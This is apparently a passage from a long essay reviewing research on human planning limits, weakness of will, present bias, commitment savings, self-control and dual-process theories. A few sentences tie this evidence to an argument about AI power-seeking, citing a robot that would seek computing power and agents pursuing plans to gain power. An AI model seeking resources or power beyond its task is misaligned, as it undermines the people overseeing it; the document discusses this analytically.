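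Someone who acted on both answers could lose money. Suppose she values the long shot at $6 and the safe bet at $4 but would rather have the safe bet. A trader sells her the long shot for $6, lets her swap it for the safe bet, and then buys the safe bet back for $4. She is $2 poorer and owns neither bet. This reversal comes only from changing the question, but people's preferences can also reverse as a temptation gets closer in time.

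### Limited agents and inconsistent agents

People may make inconsistent choices because they want incompatible things or because they lack the time, memory or calculating power to work out what would serve them best. Bounded rationality is decision-making under these limits. The economist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that a rational strategy has to suit both the environment and the mind that uses it. He proposed that people often do well to take the first option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one, a strategy he called satisficing.

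For example, a woman looking for an apartment might decide to take the first one she sees with two bedrooms and a rent below $1,500. If she sees an apartment on Elm Street first, she rents it, even though an otherwise identical one on Oak Street costs $100 less. If she had seen the Oak Street apartment first, she would have rented that one. She wants the same thing in either case and has a reasonable way of looking for it, but an economist who knew that both apartments were on the market might conclude that her preferences were contradictory.

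The revealed-preference test can't fully separate these cases. Choi and colleagues listed three reasons people might fail it: they may miscalculate or click in the wrong place, they may use a simple rule because the best answer is hard to compute, or something that affects what they want, such as the outcome they compare other outcomes with, may change between choices. Their preferences change only in the last case. Simple rules can also produce consistent choices. A participant who always put the same number of points in both accounts would get a perfect score without weighing the options.

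Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, developed Simon's idea into a way of explaining how people think. They began with a standard from computer science called bounded optimality. A program is bounded-optimal for a machine if no other program the machine could run would perform better. Unlike perfect rationality, this standard is always achievable, because it compares only programs the machine can run. Lieder and Griffiths applied it to the mind by specifying a problem and the mind's limits, then working out which method of thinking would make the best use of limited time and computation.

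On this view, some apparent errors make good use of limited resources. People who price a bet by starting from the prize and adjusting downward may stop when further adjustment would take more effort than the extra accuracy is worth. Lieder and Griffiths contrasted their approach with research in the tradition of the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, which describes bounded rationality mainly by cataloguing biases. They complained that such work often doesn't specify the mind's limits or exactly how they lead to a given mistake. They also noted that other apparent biases may arise because participants have different aims from those the experimenter assumed, or because a laboratory task differs from the situations in which people's habits normally work well.

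Resource-rational explanations are convincing only when there is independent evidence for the mental limits they assume, because a researcher who is free to choose the limits can make almost any mistake look like the best a mind could do. These explanations also take the person's goals as given. A resource-rational account of an error in pricing a bet explains how someone with a particular goal could make it, but it doesn't show that she has the same goal when she isn't pricing bets.

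Limited abilities therefore weaken the power-seeking argument less than inconsistent goals do. A limited agent can still have one stable set of goals, and its limits may give it an extra reason to want resources. Omohundro's chess robot, for example, would seek computing power because it can't calculate every line of play. But an agent whose goals conflict may want resources at one moment and give them away at the next.

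### How many moves ahead people look

Planning quickly reaches its limits because the number of possible futures multiplies with every step. A chess player with about thirty available moves has to consider about thirty replies to each. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) studied how people cope with this in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*. They had 46 volunteers move between six boxes on a screen. From each box, two keys led to two other boxes, and each move brought a gain or a loss. The volunteers had to earn as much as they could in a fixed number of moves, ranging from two to eight, with 256 possible sequences at eight moves.

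The volunteers clearly planned. On half the trials they had to enter the whole sequence before seeing any of it carried out, and a model that examined every sequence to the end predicted 77 percent of their choices. But they did worse on longer sequences, especially when the best route passed through a large loss. Huys and colleagues found that people tended to stop thinking about a route as soon as they came to a large loss. The researchers called this pruning, as in cutting branches off a tree. A model that included pruning and an attraction to boxes that had paid well in the past predicted 91 percent of choices.

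Pruning saves effort, and it didn't reduce the earnings of one group of volunteers, because there was always an equally good route that avoided the large loss. For the other two groups, the researchers made the loss smaller, so the best plan often went through it to reach a large gain. These volunteers pruned about as much as the first group and earned less as a result. They would accept the loss in a three-move problem, but tended to avoid it when the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem. The volunteers weighted losses about 1.4 times as heavily as equal gains, but this didn't explain the pruning.

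A planner who prunes in this way drops a plan without weighing the sacrifice against what it would gain. An agent might therefore overlook a bid for power that starts with a large loss. In Carlsmith's terms, the plan that leads to power would not be among those the agent considers. The experiment can't show how often this happens outside the laboratory, where people have longer to think and can ask others for advice.

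van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, used a harder problem, a version of tic-tac-toe in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a board of four squares by nine. The game has about 12 quadrillion possible positions that don't end it, so nobody can examine them all. The researchers built a model that judges positions by simple features, such as three pieces in a line, and then explores the most promising continuations. It also drops unpromising branches and sometimes overlooks a feature, as people do. With settings fitted to each player, the model predicted about 41 percent of the moves on which the researchers tested it, far more than chance. It also helped predict how long players took and where they looked.

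The model matched players best when it searched four to six moves ahead. This count includes the opponent's moves, so six moves ahead includes only three of the player's own. Players reported looking less far ahead, and van Opheusden and colleagues cautioned that the later moves in such a plan are much vaguer than the first few. A version of the model that stopped searching once its decision was unlikely to change gave lower estimates of how far ahead players planned.

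Thirty people practiced a game over five laboratory sessions, and by the last they were planning roughly one move further ahead than in the first. They also overlooked fewer features, which contributed slightly more to their improvement than deeper planning did. The same two changes appeared among 1,000 users of a mobile game during their first hundred games. When players had 20 seconds for a move instead of 5, they planned further ahead but didn't play noticeably better, apparently because they also missed more features.

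*Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) placed these findings in an old debate over whether experts mainly search further or mainly recognize patterns. The two abilities may go together. In a memory test, stronger players were better at reconstructing the features that matter in the game. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggested that seeing those features more clearly lets a player evaluate more positions in the same time and so look further ahead.

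People also adjust how far ahead they plan to suit the problem. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* compared people collecting gems in a puzzle with simulated planners that looked between one and eight steps ahead. For each set of problems, the planner that best matched people's first attempts was the shallowest one that could solve them. With an unfamiliar game, people may hardly search at all, according to *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*. So four to six moves is an estimate for one game and a certain amount of practice, not a fixed limit of the human mind.

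### From laboratory tasks to plans that last years

These experiments show that people can plan, that they use shortcuts and that practice helps them look further ahead. We can't use them to estimate how far ahead people plan their lives, because they measure planning in steps, and a step can take any amount of time. Six moves in a board game may take a minute. A student's plan to qualify as a doctor, train as a surgeon and open a clinic has only three steps, but it may take her fifteen years. She can also write the plan down, work out each step when she reaches it and rely on a medical school to organize much of the work.

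The laboratory tasks also leave out much of what makes a long plan difficult. The experimenter supplies the goal, the rules stay the same, and the session ends before the participant's goals have much time to change. The game model of van Opheusden and colleagues applies only to two-player games without chance, and many other experiments are simpler still. *Distinct developmental trajectories in the cognitive components of complex planning* points out that a widely used task requires people to think only two steps ahead. In a New York University press release republished by Medical Xpress (2023), Wei Ji Ma, one of the researchers behind the four-in-a-row study, called it crucial to connect planning in the laboratory to planning in real life. The Chinese supermarket results are a reason for caution about that connection, since customers' consistency in an experiment did not predict their consistency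 while shopping.

Research on household finances gives more direct evidence about long-term planning. Choi and colleagues cited the economists John Ameriks, Andrew Caplin and John Leahy, who found that differences in people's planning abilities help explain why some households have more wealth than others. They also cited Annamaria Lusardi and Olivia Mitchell's finding that, among American baby boomers approaching retirement, those who planned their finances tended to be wealthier, but very few people did much financial planning.

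## Weakness of will and preferences that change with time

People often fail to carry out their own plans. A household may draw up a financial plan, for example, and then spend the money on other things that come up over the following months. Philosophers have mostly asked how a person can knowingly do what she thinks is worse, while economists have asked how her preference between two options can change merely because time has passed.

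### Acting against one's better judgment

Akrasia, or weakness of will, means acting intentionally against one's own judgment of what is best. For example, a man with an exam at nine in the morning decides at midnight that he ought to go to bed, then starts another episode of a television series. Nobody is forcing him, he hasn't forgotten the exam, and he still thinks sleep would be better as he starts the episode.

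According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will*, Socrates denied in Plato's *Protagoras* that anyone who believes a better course is open to him will carry on with a worse one. He blamed apparent cases on faulty measurement, since a nearby pleasure looks bigger than the same pleasure far away, much as a nearby object does. On this view, the man at midnight has overestimated the episode and, for the moment, thinks it is the better choice.

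Aristotle thought this contradicted the plain facts, but he kept part of it. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he compared the akratic person to someone asleep, mad or drunk, who has knowledge but can't use it. A drunk man can recite verses without grasping what they mean, and someone in the grip of an appetite can say "I shouldn't eat this" in much the same way. Aristotle also distinguished people who deliberate and then give way from impetuous people who never deliberate. He didn't consider akrasia a vice, because the akratic person has the right principles but fails to act on them.

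The American philosopher Donald Davidson wanted to explain how a person could be akratic with a perfectly clear head. In *How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?* (1970), he set out three claims that each seem true but together seem inconsistent:

1. If someone wants to do A more than B, and believes he is free to do either, he will do A if he intentionally does either one.
2. If he judges that A is better than B, he wants to do A more than B.
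3. People sometimes intentionally do B while judging that A would be better.

Davidson kept all three by distinguishing two kinds of judgment. "All things considered, A is better" is a conditional judgment about what a person's reasons favor when taken together. "A is better", with no qualification, is the judgment that leads to action. The man at midnight can accept that his reasons as a whole favor sleep and still conclude, without qualification, that watching is better. A juror might accept that the evidence as a whole points to innocence and still conclude that the defendant did it. Both are irrational, though they don't contradict themselves. The man violates what Davidson called the principle of continence, that people should do whatever all their available reasons favor.

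People can act against their better judgment even when appetite isn't the cause. In one of Davidson's examples, a man who is comfortable in bed remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth. He judges that, for once, it would be better to stay in bed, but he gets up and brushes them anyway.

The philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum noted that many philosophers reject Davidson's claim that the weak-willed person makes an unqualified judgment in favor of what he does. Some think people can act against even their unqualified judgments. Either way, a person's considered view of what is best doesn't always determine what he does, whereas in a unified planner it would.

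### Abandoning a resolution

In 1999 the philosopher Richard Holton argued that the debate about weakness of will had concentrated on the wrong failure. *Weakness of Will and Responsibility for Action* (Perring, 2008) summarizes his view that weak-willed people change their minds too easily and give up their resolutions. Suppose a woman resolves to stop smoking on Monday. By Monday afternoon, she has persuaded herself that a stressful week is the wrong time to stop, and she lights a cigarette. She is weak-willed in Holton's sense, but she isn't akratic, or acting against her own judgment, because she is doing what she now thinks best.

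Holton understood a resolution as an intention that people form to resist temptations they expect. In his view, they show weakness of will if they revise it too readily when one of those temptations arrives. Other changes of mind can be sensible, such as a runner giving up on a marathon because she has broken her ankle.

In the opposite case, people are strong-willed in acting against their best judgment, as *Strong-willed Akrasia* (Yao, 2017) discusses. A man who has sworn to ruin his former business partner, for instance, may come to see the feud as foolish and still pursue it for ten years. He carries out his plan with great persistence even though his judgment no longer controls his behavior.

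Philosophers disagree about which failure is more basic. *Akrasia and Ordinary Weakness of Will* defends an Aristotelian view that akrasia is the central case and that abandoned resolutions are unsuccessful attempts to deal with it. Holton later became less sure that he had captured what people ordinarily mean by weakness of will. After running experiments, he and May tentatively proposed in *What in the world is weakness of will?* that the everyday concept has no strict definition and that several factors influence how people apply it.

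The failure Holton described is a lack of execution coherence, as in Carlsmith's example of the gym resolution. It is easier to study than akrasia, because recording whether people stick to a plan does not require knowing what they think is best when they abandon it.

### The present-bias formula

Present bias is extra weight on what happens now, which makes a person reverse earlier preferences when a temptation or cost arrives. In the formula that economists most often use, an immediate reward counts at its full face value, while a reward t periods away counts for only a fraction of its face value:

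β · δᵗ

The factor δ represents ordinary impatience and applies once for every period of delay, while β applies only once, to everything that isn't immediate. A β of 1 means no present bias, and a lower β means a stronger bias.

Suppose a woman has a β of 0.6 and a δ of 1, and each period is a day. If she can have $100 today or $110 tomorrow, the $100 is worth 100 to her and the $110 is worth 0.6 × 110 = 66, so she takes the $100. If she can have $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days, the values are 0.6 × 100 = 60 and 0.6 × 110 = 66, so she prefers to wait for the $110. But after 30 days, the second choice is the same as the first. If she can choose again, she takes the $100, although she has learned nothing new about either payment.

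Ordinary impatience can't produce this reversal. If β were 1, she would choose the later payment whenever 110 × δ was greater than 100, however far away the two payments were. With a β of 0.6, both payments are multiplied by 0.6 when both are in the future, so β doesn't affect which one she prefers. It matters only when the smaller payment is immediate, because then only the larger one is multiplied by 0.6.

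Effort works the same way. Suppose a trip to the gym takes effort worth 8 and later brings health benefits worth 12. When the woman thinks about going next week, the trip is worth 0.6 × 12 − 0.6 × 8 = 2.4, so she plans to go. On the day itself, the effort is immediate and the trip is worth 0.6 × 12 − 8 = −0.8, so she stays home.

Economists call her naive if she expects to keep to her plan and sophisticated if she foresees that she won't. A sophisticated person may pay to restrict her own choices. In the example with the two payments, she would pay up to $6 today, the difference between 66 and 60, to guarantee that she gets the $110.

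Her goals are stable in the sense that she cares about money and health as much in March as she did in January, and β and δ stay the same. But her ranking of particular options changes, and that is enough to disrupt any long plan whose sacrifices come before its rewards, including a plan to gain power. The formula doesn't show that she is akratic, since she always takes the option she values most at the time.

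### Gym contracts

*Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) compared the contracts that people chose at three New England health clubs with how often they exercised. It used three years of records for 7,752 members, whose attendance was tracked by cards they handed in at the front desk. At two of the clubs, the standard monthly contract cost up to $85 and renewed automatically until the member canceled. An annual contract cost ten times the monthly fee and ended after a year unless the member signed up again. People could also buy a ten-visit pass for $100.

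Gym members who chose a monthly contract costing more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average and paid more than $17 per expected visit. About 80 percent of them would have saved money by paying for each visit. On average, they paid the club about $1,400 over their membership and could have saved about $600 of it. These calculations cover only a minority of members, because employers subsidized many of the others.

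Members predicted 9.5 visits a month but averaged 4.17. On average, 2.31 full months passed between a monthly member's last visit and the end of her contract, although she could cancel in person or by sending a note. People on monthly contracts were also 17 percent more likely than people on annual contracts to stay enrolled for more than a year, although they were paying extra for the freedom to leave. A sophisticated member might deliberately choose a contract with no fee per visit because she is more likely to go if she doesn't have to pay at the door, but this doesn't explain why members overestimated their visits or took so long to cancel.

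DellaVigna and Malmendier thought overconfidence was the simplest explanation, but left open what the members were overconfident about. The members may have overestimated their self-control, as a naive person with present bias would, or how efficiently they would handle the demands on their time, a mistake that someone with stable preferences could make. Pressure from sales staff could also explain most of the findings, but not the members' inaccurate predictions.

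A later trial found a similar gap between prediction and behavior. Quartz's *the surefire way to motivate yourself to go to the gym* reported that 836 new gym members predicted they would go three times a week on average, but they went about twice in the first week and were going about once a week after eight weeks. Some could earn a $30 or $60 gift card by going nine times in six weeks, but the offer made no significant difference.

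### Savings accounts that lock money away

If people know that their preferences will change, some should want to restrict their future choices. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin tested this in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006) with a rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao. They designed an account that locked a client's savings until she reached a date or savings target she had chosen, except in an emergency or if she moved away. It paid the same 4 percent interest as an ordinary account, so the restriction was its only special feature.

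The researchers first surveyed 1,777 current and former clients, asking them to choose between a smaller sum now and a larger one in a month, such as 200 pesos now or 300 in a month. About fifteen minutes later, they asked about the same sums, but with the smaller paid in six months and the larger in seven. About 27.5 percent of clients were more patient about the distant choice, as the present-bias formula predicts. Another 19.8 percent were less patient about it, and the researchers thought most of these answers were noise. Just over half showed neither pattern.

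They then offered the account to 710 clients chosen at random, and 202 opened one. Women whose answers fitted present bias were 15.8 percentage points more likely to open one than other women, while for men the difference was small and not statistically significant. Reversals in the other direction didn't predict who would open an account. Ashraf and colleagues suggested that women were more aware of the problem because they usually manage the household's money in that region. Some may also have wanted to keep their savings away from relatives, a motive unrelated to self-control.

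After a year, clients assigned to receive the offer had increased their bank savings by 411 pesos (about $8) more than a control group had. The difference was about 80 percent of their initial bank savings, but the estimate was imprecise and statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. Half the new accounts still held only the opening deposit of 100 pesos. A third group of clients had received a visit encouraging them to save, but no offer of the account. Their average savings didn't differ significantly from those of clients assigned to receive the offer, who were nevertheless 6.4 percentage points more likely to increase their savings by more than 20 percent.

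The clients who did use the account seem to have valued the restriction. Within the year, 110 accounts reached their chosen date, and clients renewed 109 of them instead of withdrawing the money. Most clients also bought a locked box for collecting coins at home, and only the bank had the key. The box was easy to break, so it was mainly a psychological barrier. Later trials have varied the design, and a review of twelve of them by J-PAL (2021), a poverty research center, concluded that no single product suits everyone.

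### Self-control in childhood and wealth in adulthood

People also differ in how well they resist temptation, and the differences appear early. The psychologist Terrie Moffitt and her colleagues followed 1,037 children born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972 and 1973. They combined reports from parents, teachers, researchers and the children themselves into one score for each child's self-control between the ages of three and eleven. *Comments on "Crime and the Family"* (Moffitt and Ross, 2011) summarized the results at age 32. Children with poor self-control were less likely to save as adults and had acquired fewer assets such as homes, investments and retirement plans. They also had more trouble managing money, and childhood self-control predicted this better than IQ or parents' social class did.

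The association held across the whole range of scores. Among the fifth with the least self-control as children, 46 percent worked in low-status jobs and 43 percent had a criminal conviction, compared with 24 and 13 percent among the fifth with the most. *Children's Self-Control and the Health and Wealth of their Nation* (Moffitt, 2012) reported a similar pattern for income and savings at age 38.

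Moffitt and Ross described the study as observational and correlational, so it can't establish that self-control made people richer. The researchers adjusted for social class and IQ, but families differ in many other ways. In a different sample, *Disentangling the Influence of Socioeconomic Risks on Children's Early Self‐Control* found that parents' education, occupation, income and home ownership, and the mother's age, were separately associated with self-control at age three. In *The Taboo Against Explicit Causal Inference in Nonexperimental Psychology*, Grosz, Rohrer and Thoemmes (2020) used the Dunedin paper as an example of research that implies a causal conclusion without stating one, because the paper calls self-control a clear target for policy.

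Comparing siblings removes some of these doubts. Among 504 pairs of non-identical, same-sex British twins, the twin with less self-control at five was more likely to have started smoking, to be doing badly at school and to be behaving antisocially at twelve. But the twins were still children, so the comparison provides no direct evidence about adult wealth. The Dunedin score also measures more than execution coherence, since it covers restlessness, poor attention and low tolerance of frustration as well as giving up on goals.

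### Ego depletion and the marshmallow test

Two well-known findings about self-control now look much weaker. The first is ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a resource that runs low with use. If it were correct, people would be especially likely to abandon their plans after a day of resisting temptation. Researchers usually tested the theory by giving people one task that required self-control and then measuring their performance on another. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise*, wrote that their earlier review of published experiments had found a medium-sized effect of 0.62 standard deviations. When another team later corrected for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, the estimate fell close to zero.

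In 2016, *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* tested the theory on 2,141 people in 23 laboratories. The effect was trivial in size and not significantly different from zero, as Drummond and Philipp (2017) noted in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*. Defenders of the theory blamed the first task, in which participants crossed out certain letters *e* in a text. In a commentary on the replication, Dang (2016) pointed out that participants in the original version first got used to crossing out every *e* and then had to override the habit. The replication left out the habit-forming step, so its task may not have depleted anyone's self-control.

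A second project used other procedures in 36 laboratories with 3,531 participants. In *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021) found an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The data were four times as likely if there was no effect as they were under the researchers' prediction of a moderate one. When the researchers included people their rules had excluded, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant, but still tiny. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, argued that the project did not settle the matter. Even so, ego-depletion theory no longer has enough support to justify using it to explain why people abandon their plans.

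The marshmallow test has replicated better. In the late 1960s, the psychologist Walter Mischel began offering preschool children at Stanford a choice between a small treat now and a better one if they could wait. Later studies found that those who had waited longer did better as teenagers. Watts, Duncan and Quan (2018), in *Revisiting the Marshmallow Test*, examined a larger and more varied sample, concentrating on children whose mothers hadn't finished college. Each extra minute of waiting at age four predicted about a tenth of a standard deviation more academic achievement at fifteen. This correlation was half as large as the original, and it shrank by two-thirds once the researchers adjusted for family background, early cognitive ability and the home environment.

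Collins, in *The marshmallow test held up OK*, noted that children in the new study waited at most 7 minutes, compared with 15 to 20 in the original, and that most of the predictive power came from the first 20 seconds. The adjustments may also have removed some of what the test measures, if the ability to wait is partly a cognitive ability. Watts, in the Association for Psychological Science's *A New Approach to the Marshmallow Test Yields Complicated Findings*, expected that teaching children to wait without improving their broader abilities would probably have very small effects on their later lives.

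Waiting also depends on trust. *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions* describes an experiment in which children waited about 12 minutes on average under ordinary conditions, while those who had seen an adult break commitments waited only about 7 to 9 minutes. Even a patient child has a good reason to eat the first marshmallow if she doubts that the second will arrive.

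### Plans, promises and institutions

Despite these failures, people finish degrees, pay off mortgages and raise children. The philosopher Michael Bratman offered an explanation in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). He argued that an intention is more than a strong desire, because it settles what a person will do and so shapes their later thinking. Once a woman intends to open a bakery in the spring, she stops reconsidering whether to go to law school instead and starts looking for premises. She can choose the oven later, because a plan can start out partial. The plan also rules out options that conflict with it, such as a job abroad in April.

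For this to work, she has to treat the question as closed unless something important changes. Reconsidering takes time and may waste the steps she has already taken, and other people can't coordinate with someone who might change her mind every day. Bratman thought people need plans because they have a limited capacity to deliberate. An agent that could always work out the best action instantly would need plans much less. A plan can therefore organize years of a person's behavior even if she has no single ranking of everything she cares about. Once the woman has signed a lease, she behaves much like someone who has decided that baking is a better life than law, even if she never decided that.

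Temptation is harder for this account. When present bias reverses a person's preference, she reaches a different answer if she reconsiders, and it isn't obvious why her earlier plan should count for more than what she wants now. Bratman later suggested that she often has reason to keep to the plan if she can foresee that she would be glad she did and would regret giving in. A skeptic can reply that a preference she will have next week has no more authority than the one she has today.

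People don't have to resist temptation afresh each time, because they can arrange things so that giving in has a penalty or takes effort. Breaking a promise to a friend, for example, puts the friendship at risk. Ashraf and colleagues listed mortgages, pension plans and even the withholding of too much tax among the arrangements that help people in rich countries save. They also described Save More Tomorrow, an American program by the economists Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler, in which employees agreed in advance to put part of their future pay raises into retirement savings. Participants could leave at any time, but most stayed, and over 40 months their savings rose from 3.5 to 13.6 percent of their income. Like the gym members who were slow to cancel, most of them left an earlier decision in place, which in their case helped them save.

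## Whether one mind contains several agents

An employee who agrees in March to save part of her September pay raise is restraining herself. It is natural to describe her as two people, one who wants to save and another who will want to spend. If this were literally true, humans would have no single center of control, and each part of a mind could pursue its own plans. Theorists call a part of a mind a subagent when they model it as having its own goals, which can conflict with those of other parts.

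A mind might also contain conflicting processes that have no goals. A car has separate systems for steering and braking, and on ice they can work against each other, but neither has a goal. Psychologists have good evidence that more than one process shapes human choices, but it is much harder to show that any of them is an agent.

### Two kinds of thinking

According to dual-process theory, people think in two ways. One is fast and automatic, and the other is slow and relies heavily on working memory, the small store of information a person can hold in mind and use at once. Popular accounts call these System 1 and System 2, and often portray System 1 as unconscious, emotional and error-prone, and System 2 as conscious, logical and correct.

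Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, defended a narrower version of dual-process theory. On their account, Type 1 processes run automatically when triggered and need little working memory. Type 2 processes depend on working memory and let people reason about imaginary situations without confusing them with real ones. The two types often differ in speed, consciousness and accuracy, but these differences don't define them. Evans and Stanovich had stopped using "System 1" because it suggests a single system, while Type 1 processes range from emotional reactions to well-practiced skills.

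Some of their evidence came from logic puzzles. In one set of experiments, 71 percent of participants accepted the invalid argument that because nothing addictive is cheap and some cigarettes are cheap, some addictive things are not cigarettes. Only 10 percent accepted an argument of the same form that concluded that some millionaires are not rich. When later researchers hurried people or made them remember something else while they reasoned, people reasoned less logically and relied more on whether the conclusion was believable. If the puzzles had simply become harder, people should have made more random errors instead.

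The people in these experiments had one goal, to answer correctly, and two ways of reaching an answer. Having two kinds of processing doesn't imply having two sets of goals. Careful reasoning can serve a craving, as when a man who is trying to give up sweets works out which bakery is open at midnight, and an automatic habit such as brushing his teeth can serve a long-term aim. Evans and Stanovich wrote that autonomous processes pursue "short-leashed goals" unless a higher level of control overrides them, and flinching from a ball might count as having such a goal. But they were describing levels of control within one person, and they insisted that only the person, not a process within her, can be rational or irrational.

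In *The Mythical Number Two*, Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) attacked the idea that mental processes come in two types, one that is intentional, controllable, conscious and effortful, and one that is the opposite. They argued that nobody had shown that these features go together. An experienced driver, for example, changes gear intentionally but with almost no effort and often without noticing. Pennycook and colleagues (2018), including Evans and Stanovich, replied in *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology* that dual-process theory needs only one defining feature. Melnikoff and Bargh answered in *The Insidious Number Two* that a feature that correlated with nothing else would yield no predictions. They also quoted passages in which their opponents had listed several features together.

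Their objection is strong against the popular idea that each person has an impulsive self and a sensible self, because the traits assigned to each self don't reliably occur together. It is weaker against Evans and Stanovich, whose definition predicts that a memory task will disrupt some kinds of thinking much more than others.

### How deliberation starts

If deliberation were an agent in charge of the rest of the mind, something would have to decide when it should step in. In many theories, it steps in when an intuitive answer conflicts with the answer deliberation would give. In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, the psychologist De Neys (2022) pointed out that nobody could detect this conflict without having already deliberated. Adding an inner supervisor to compare the two answers doesn't help, because the supervisor would have to wait for deliberation to produce one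 of them.

De Neys proposed that intuition often supplies both the wrong answer and the right one. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. Researchers have asked people to answer such puzzles immediately, often while remembering something else, and then again with as much time as they liked. Most people who were right the second time had also been right the first time. In a large study that De Neys cited, limiting deliberation reduced accuracy on a range of such puzzles only from 62 to 52 percent.

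In his model, a person starts deliberating when two intuitions are about equally strong. If I₁ and I₂ are their strengths, on a scale from 0 to 1, her uncertainty is

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

If the intuitions have strengths of 0.9 and 0.2, the uncertainty is only 0.3, and she gives the stronger answer without further thought. Strengths of 0.8 and 0.7 give an uncertainty of 0.9, which may be enough to make her stop and think. Deliberation then strengthens or weakens the intuitions until one is far enough ahead.

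This model needs no inner supervisor, so it counts against a literal single center of control. But its competing parts are possible answers, which have no goals. De Neys also conceded that no experiment can completely rule out a moment of deliberation before the first answer. Some of his commentators went further. Hayes, Stephens and Dunn (2023), in *Unifying theories of reasoning and decision making*, saw little justification for keeping two types of thinking, and Frankish (2023), in *Toward dual-process theory 3.0*, suggested that automatic processes generate and sustain deliberation as well as starting it.

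### Habit and planning in the two-step task

In *Model-Based Influences on Humans' Choices and Striatal Prediction Errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a game that separates habit from planning. In each of 201 rounds, 17 volunteers first chose between two symbols. Each symbol usually led to its own pair of options, but 30 percent of the time it led to the other symbol's pair. The volunteers then chose from that pair and either won money or didn't. The chances of winning changed slowly, so the volunteers had to keep learning.

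Suppose a volunteer chooses symbol A, lands by chance on the pair that usually follows symbol B, and wins. If she learns by habit (model-free learning), she will choose A again because that choice was rewarded. If she plans (model-based learning), she will use her knowledge of which pair usually follows each symbol and switch to B, which is more likely to lead back to the pair where she won.

Both influences showed in the volunteers' choices and in the activity of the ventral striatum, a brain region that earlier research had linked to model-free learning. This suggests that the two methods aren't neatly separate in the brain. In *The Curse of Planning* (2013), Otto, Gershman and colleagues found that people relied less on planning when a second task occupied their working memory.

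The size of the habit effect is less certain. Feher da Silva and Hare (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, gave people clearer instructions and found that they then relied almost entirely on planning. Some of the apparent habit in earlier experiments may therefore have come from people who misunderstood the task. Even when habit and planning both influence a choice, they are two ways of earning the same money. The two-step task is evidence that planning may govern only part of what a person does, but it does not show that a second agent governs the rest.

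### The planner and the doer

Some economists think a person has parts with separate interests. In a lecture that Chicago Booth published, Richard Thaler recalled putting out a bowl of cashews before dinner. His guests quickly ate half of them, and when he hid the bowl in the pantry, they thanked him. In standard economic theory, taking away an option can't make people better off, because they could always have turned it down.

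Thaler and the economist Hersh Shefrin offered an explanation in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (1977), published in a journal in 1981. They modeled a person as a small organization in which a farsighted planner manages a shortsighted doer, much as an employer manages a worker. The doer takes the actions and cares only about pleasure now, while the planner wants the greatest total pleasure over time. She can make a rule that limits the doer's options, such as keeping nuts in the pantry. She can also make the doer feel guilty about each nut he eats. Guilt leads him to stop sooner but makes the nuts he does eat less enjoyable, so a rule may be better if one is available.

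The planner and the doer exist at the same time, whereas the present-bias formula describes a conflict between a person now and the same person later. In its background paper for Thaler's economics prize, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) highlighted the planner-doer model's prediction that a compulsory pension should increase people's total savings, because it makes them save without using willpower and they shouldn't fully offset it by saving less elsewhere. A 2014 study by Chetty and colleagues supported this prediction. But inattention could produce the same result, since someone who never looks at her pension won't adjust her other savings.

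Kable and Glimcher (2007), in *The neural correlates of subjective value during intertemporal choice*, found that activity in the same brain regions tracked how much people valued both immediate and delayed rewards. This is hard to reconcile with a separate region that values only the present. A 2004 experiment by McClure and colleagues, cited by Evans and Stanovich, had seemed to place the two selves in separate brain regions. It linked choices of immediate money to the limbic system, which is involved in emotion, and choices of delayed money to the prefrontal cortex.

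### Two selves or one self with a cost

Fudenberg and Levine's *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control* (2006) develops a more precise version of this idea. It models a person as a patient long-run self and a series of short-run selves, each of which acts in a single period. They agree about what is good within a period and differ only in whether they care about later periods. In each period, the long-run self decides how much self-control to use, and then the short-run self acts. Self-control changes what the short-run self prefers but makes both selves worse off.

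Fudenberg and Levine proved that these selves together behave like one person who maximizes her enjoyment now plus her later benefits, minus a cost of self-control. In most of their applications, this cost depends on the gap in immediate enjoyment between the most tempting option available and the one she chooses.

For example, if the effort needed for self-control equals the square of the temptation's strength, resisting a temptation that is twice as strong takes four times as much effort.

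| Dessert | Enjoyment now | Later benefit | Value when there is no cake | Value when there is cake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 1 | 5 | 6 − 1² = 5 | 6 − 2² = 2 |
| Cookie | 2 | 2 | 4 − 0² = 4 | 4 − 1² = 3 |
| Cake | 3 | −3 | Not available | 0 − 0² = 0 |

In Fudenberg and Levine's model, a person may choose fruit over a cookie when those are the only desserts, but choose the cookie when there is also cake, even though she doesn't eat the cake. She maximizes the same quantity both times, the long-run benefit of the dessert minus the cost of self-control. But no single ranking of desserts explains both choices, so an economist who looked only at what she ate would conclude that her preferences were incoherent. The cost depends on the gap in immediate pleasure between the most tempting dessert available and the one she chooses. If the cost were equal to the gap, she would choose fruit both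 times. Fudenberg and Levine adopted a cost that rises more steeply to explain experiments such as one by Shiv and Fedorikhin, in which people who had to remember a seven-digit number chose cake over fruit salad more often than people who had to remember two digits.

Fudenberg and Levine found the language of several selves suggestive but wrote that their model could just as well describe a single self with two interacting subsystems. The model predicts the same choices on either reading, so those choices can't show whether a person contains two selves.

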